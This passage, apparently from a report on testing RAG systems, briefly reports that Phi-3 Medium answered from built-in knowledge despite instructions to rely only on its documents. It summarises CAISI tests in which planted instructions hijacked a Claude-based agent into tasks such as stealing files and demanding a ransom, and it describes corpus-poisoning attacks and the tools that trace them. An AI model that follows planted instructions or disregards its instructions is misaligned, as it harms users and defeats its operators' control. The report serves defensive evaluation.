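The researchers also replaced the relevant documents with random ones. A model that relies only on its documents should then get almost nothing right, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 0.3%. Phi-3 Medium still answered 28.8% correctly, so it was using built-in knowledge despite its instructions. This test is useful because correcting the corpus may not correct the answers of a model that relies only partly on it.

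When researchers propose a new defence, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, recommends measuring competing qualities together and plotting them on one chart. A version of the system that is better on one measure and no worse on the others is a clear improvement. If a version prevents more attacks but refuses more harmless questions, someone has to decide which matters more for that product.

Results for different kinds of harm should also be reported separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of planted instructions on an agent that used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. That average gives the same weight to sending a harmless email as to stealing and deleting the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. When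 the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%, so the report should also include the number of attempts.

### Why one judge is not enough

Most of these measurements depend on a judge model, and judges disagree. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

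κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected if each judge flagged answers at random, at its usual rate. If two judges each flag 15% of answers, they would agree by chance on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about 0.61.

Llama Guard and WildGuard had a kappa of 0.66, while the other two pairs had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. The gaps were much larger for some subjects, as shown by these shares of answers flagged as harmful.

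| Subject of the question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

A bank that tested its chatbot with ShieldGemma alone would conclude that the chatbot almost never helps with fraud. This is probably because ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and fraud fits none of these well. The gap doesn't show in ShieldGemma's overall rate, because it flags more answers than the other tools on subjects such as chemical weapons.

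A majority vote only partly solves this. If ShieldGemma flags almost no answers about fraud, such an answer counts as harmful only when both of the other judges flag it. The same voting rule therefore makes it harder for an answer about fraud to count as harmful than for one about chemical weapons.

The judges agreed better when their ratings were averaged over many answers, generally showing the same pattern across models and conditions. One judge may therefore be enough to compare two versions of a system, but the percentage of answers it rates as harmful shouldn't be read as the true rate of harm.

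Indira Saravanan and Fraser recommend choosing a judge that suits the application, using several where possible and adding human oversight. People can label some answers that the judges disagree on, along with a random sample in case all the judges miss the same harm. People should also check any model that sorts refusals by type. In this study, such a model agreed with human annotators 85% of the time.

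### What 300 clean tests can show

The rule that n clean tests leave room for a failure rate of about 3/n comes from a short calculation. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with a perfect score, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

A system that passes all 300 of its tests could still fail as often as once in every hundred uses. For a product that answers 100,000 questions a day, that could mean up to 1,000 failures a day. To lower the maximum likely failure rate to 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure.

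Dividing the tests among subjects leaves less evidence about each one. With 30 tests on each of ten subjects and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for any single subject is about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. Ten rewordings of one question also provide less information than ten different questions, because the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together.

The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will face, but an attacker can choose the worst case. Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer to every question about one discontinued product, and such questions make up 1% of its traffic. A random sample of 300 questions has about a 5% chance of including no questions about that product. An attacker who discovers the weakness can trigger it every time, even though the average failure rate is only 1%.

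Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt. In CAISI's tests, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 81% when testers developed new attacks for the specific model.

### Keeping records and testing again

After release, the most useful record is a log of which passages went into each answer. It should include the user's question, any rewritten search query, the text of each passage in the order the model read it, and the versions of the model and instructions. For an agent, the log should also include tool calls, outgoing requests and saved memories.

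A web address is a poor substitute for the passage itself because the page may have changed since the system retrieved it, as the Reddit thread about cholesterol did.

OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends keeping detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. This would stop a dishonest employee who plants a document from deleting the evidence. But the logs will contain users' questions and extracts from private files, so the team also has to restrict access to them and decide how long to keep them.

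The team should repeat all the tests when it changes the model, the embedding model, the instructions or the way it splits documents. A supplier may also update a hosted model without changing the model's name, and the team can detect this by running a few fixed questions every day.

Documents change too often for a full test after every edit. Instead, the team can run only the retriever on a few thousand typical questions after each update, compare the top-k passages with the previous ones, and test full answers only where the passages have changed. Live web search results change constantly, so testing them on a schedule is more practical.

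### Tracing a bad answer to its documents

When a user reports a false answer, the log shows which passages the model read but not which of them caused the error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe a tool called RAGForensics that looks for the cause. It starts with the question and the reported answer, and works as follows:

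1. It retrieves the top-k passages for the question.
2. A language model reads each passage separately and judges whether it pushes a reader towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. The tool sets aside the passages that do, and searches again without them.
4. It stops when it has found k passages that don't support the reported answer.

The repeated search matters because an attacker may have planted more texts than fit in the context. If there are 40 planted texts and the system retrieves five at a time, it can retrieve another five after the five in the log are deleted. RAGForensics remained accurate when the researchers increased the number of planted texts per question from five to 40.

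The researchers tested the tool on nine combinations of attacks and datasets, with 50 false answers for each. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the passages correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the genuine passages and missing at most 3.2% of the planted ones. Asking the model which passages it had used was less reliable, and missed between 17% and 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts. The researchers also tried two attacks designed to mislead the judge. Accuracy never fell below 96.4%, though other attacks might be more effective.

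In the main tests, every reported answer was one that an attacker had planted, but real complaints are less reliable. The tool treats every reported answer as wrong, so a report about a correct answer could lead it to flag the accurate documents that support it. A company could report a true but unwelcome statement about its product to try to get the source removed. Someone therefore needs to check the facts before deleting a flagged document.

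Other false answers come from the model's built-in knowledge. To identify these, the researchers remove the flagged passages and ask the question again. If the same false answer comes back, they conclude that an attack didn't cause it. They then add a correct document, worded so that the retriever will find it, as PoisonedRAG does with false documents. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that aim for any wrong answer rather than a particular one, because the answer then gives too little information about its source.

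Newer tools address some of these limits. RAGCharacter, from *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), uses the logged passages to trace an answer to the exact characters responsible, so a team could hide one planted sentence and keep the rest of a long discussion. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which looks for planted documents before anyone has complained and without knowing the attacker's answer. It could therefore help find falsehoods that no user notices. In the paper's comparison, TRACE detected planted documents better than RAGForensics and took less time per question.

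### Removing the document and what came from it

In the earlier example, a customer claims in a support ticket that refunds are available for 90 days, when the real limit is 30. The chatbot has begun to repeat the claim, and another customer complains when the company refuses a refund.

The first step is to stop the system from retrieving the ticket, which can take seconds even if the investigation takes days. The team should keep a copy outside the corpus as evidence. The original ticket can stay in the company's records.

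The false claim may also exist elsewhere. The index may hold several overlapping passages from the same ticket, and a stored answer may contain the claim. An employee may have pasted the chatbot's answer into a guide that is now in the corpus, and an assistant may have saved "refunds last 90 days" as a memory. Searching for the ticket's identifier will find passages and logged answers, but the team has to search for the claim itself, in several wordings, to find copies that people or models have rewritten.

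If the source is a web page, the team can block the page in its own system and report it to the site's owner, but other copies may remain online. The team then repeats the original question in several wordings, checks that the answers are now correct, and adds the case to its regular tests.

The company can also use the log to identify the other customers whose answers drew on the ticket. Correcting the ticket won't fix the answers they already received, so the company should tell them what was wrong, give the correct information and explain what they can do if they relied on the false answer. In this case it might honour the 90 days. A wrong drug dose would require much faster contact, and if data leaked, the company may be legally required to notify people.

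The team also needs to work out how the document got in. If any customer can write a ticket that the chatbot treats as company policy, removing this ticket does not stop someone from adding another.

### What OWASP and NIST ask for

The guidance on embeddings in OWASP's 2025 list of risks covers much of this routine. It recommends that developers control who can retrieve which documents, check sources, regularly audit the collection for hidden text and poisoning, keep logs, and monitor how retrieval changes the model's behaviour. Its example of such a change is a chatbot that becomes less sympathetic to someone worried about student debt. Its recommendation to accept data only from trusted and verified sources is realistic for a company index but would rule out most open web search.

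OWASP (2026) has since published a new list, which draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, excessive agency (giving a system more power to act than is safe) is third, and weaknesses in embeddings are ninth. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, advises developers to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

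NIST gives similar advice in its 2025 report. Because current defences don't stop every attack, NIST suggests that developers assume prompt injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text and design their systems accordingly, for example by using several models with different permissions. It also wants researchers to try to break the defences they propose. Testing before release can't rule out every attack, but NIST considers it worthwhile because it can make attacks require more effort than many attackers are willing to put in.

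NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI and plans a version for assistants built on language models. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated in October 2026, when the project took its new name under a presidential order. The only outline available so far for a particular use covers predictive AI, so a team building a RAG system now has to choose its own controls from the general guidance.
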